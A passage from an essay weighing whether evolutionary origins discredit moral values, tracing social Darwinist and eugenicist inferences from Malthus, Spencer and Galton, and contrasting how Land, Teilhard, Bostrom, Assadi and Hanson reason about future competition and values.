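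A harder objection is that selection would have given people whatever feelings helped them to reproduce, whether or not those feelings were morally correct. How much this matters depends on what morality is. Moral realists believe that moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks. One of them, commenting on *Neo Social Darwinism*, compares morality to physics, which is true even though people also learned it through cultural evolution. But an experiment can eventually expose a false theory in physics by contradicting its predictions, and it is much less clear what would expose a false moral belief. Realists therefore have some reason to trust their moral feelings less.

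The objection has little force for people who think that values rest on what they care about after reflection. Parents' love for their children evolved because it helped the children survive. Knowing this gives parents no reason to love them less, because love is not a belief that could be false.

The objection also applies to whatever values win in the future. If an origin in selection discredits a value, it discredits the values of the descendants Hanson describes at least as much as our own, so it can't be a reason to prefer theirs. But that origin does give people a reason to keep examining their values. Distrust of strangers, for instance, may have protected small bands of hunters and have nothing else to recommend it.

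### The inferences that social Darwinists made

Writers were drawing political lessons from the struggle for existence before Darwin published. Sen recounts that the economist Thomas Malthus, whose work on population influenced Darwin, opposed paying poor families according to their size and was hostile to hospitals for abandoned babies. *Jungle versus Garden* explains that Spencer thought governments should not interfere with competition among people because no government interferes with it among other living things. Eugenicists such as Darwin's cousin Francis Galton drew nearly the opposite conclusion and wanted to aid selection by limiting reproduction among people they considered less fit. Some proposed forced sterilisation. Others took conquest as proof of racial superiority. Moore's dry comment on the supposed superiority of white people to Native Americans was "We can kill them more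 easily than they can kill us."

The same idea thus led some people to demand that the state do nothing and others to demand that it control who had children. According to Sen, both groups judged progress by the quality of the species instead of the quality of its members' lives, so neither paid much attention to changing the world to suit the people in it.

People disagree about how far Darwin's theory was responsible for these policies. Paul (2003), in *Darwin, social Darwinism and eugenics*, contrasts opponents who said the theory led directly to them with defenders who saw them as a perversion of it. Historians also warn against exaggerating the social Darwinist movement. Robert Bannister's *Social Darwinism* describes the term as a label for opponents that "virtually no one adopted". Bowler (2009) adds that late nineteenth-century scientists had strong doubts about natural selection,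 so it would be surprising if thinkers in other fields had accepted it blindly.

Land openly revives the old inference from facts about evolution to what is good. He treats the fact that struggle produced human abilities as a reason to let it continue. Teilhard's version is closer to Spencer's, because he reads humanity's proper goal from the direction of evolution. Forecasters such as Bostrom and Assadi avoid the inference. They predict what competition would favour and then ask whether anyone should want it.

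Hanson avoids it too, but his approach has a weakness that the others' lacks, because his reasons against atrocities depend on the circumstances. He says an evolutionary analysis does not obviously recommend war, racism or genocide, since such acts invite retaliation, the victims might have made better allies, and a culture can gain by sticking to its principles. He concedes that he "can't guarantee" that the analysis will never recommend such things. He doubts that people with firmer principles will always obey them, and notes that cultural evolution may long outlive the principles. But someone who thinks genocide is wrong in itself would still have a reason to refuse even if the analysis recommended it.
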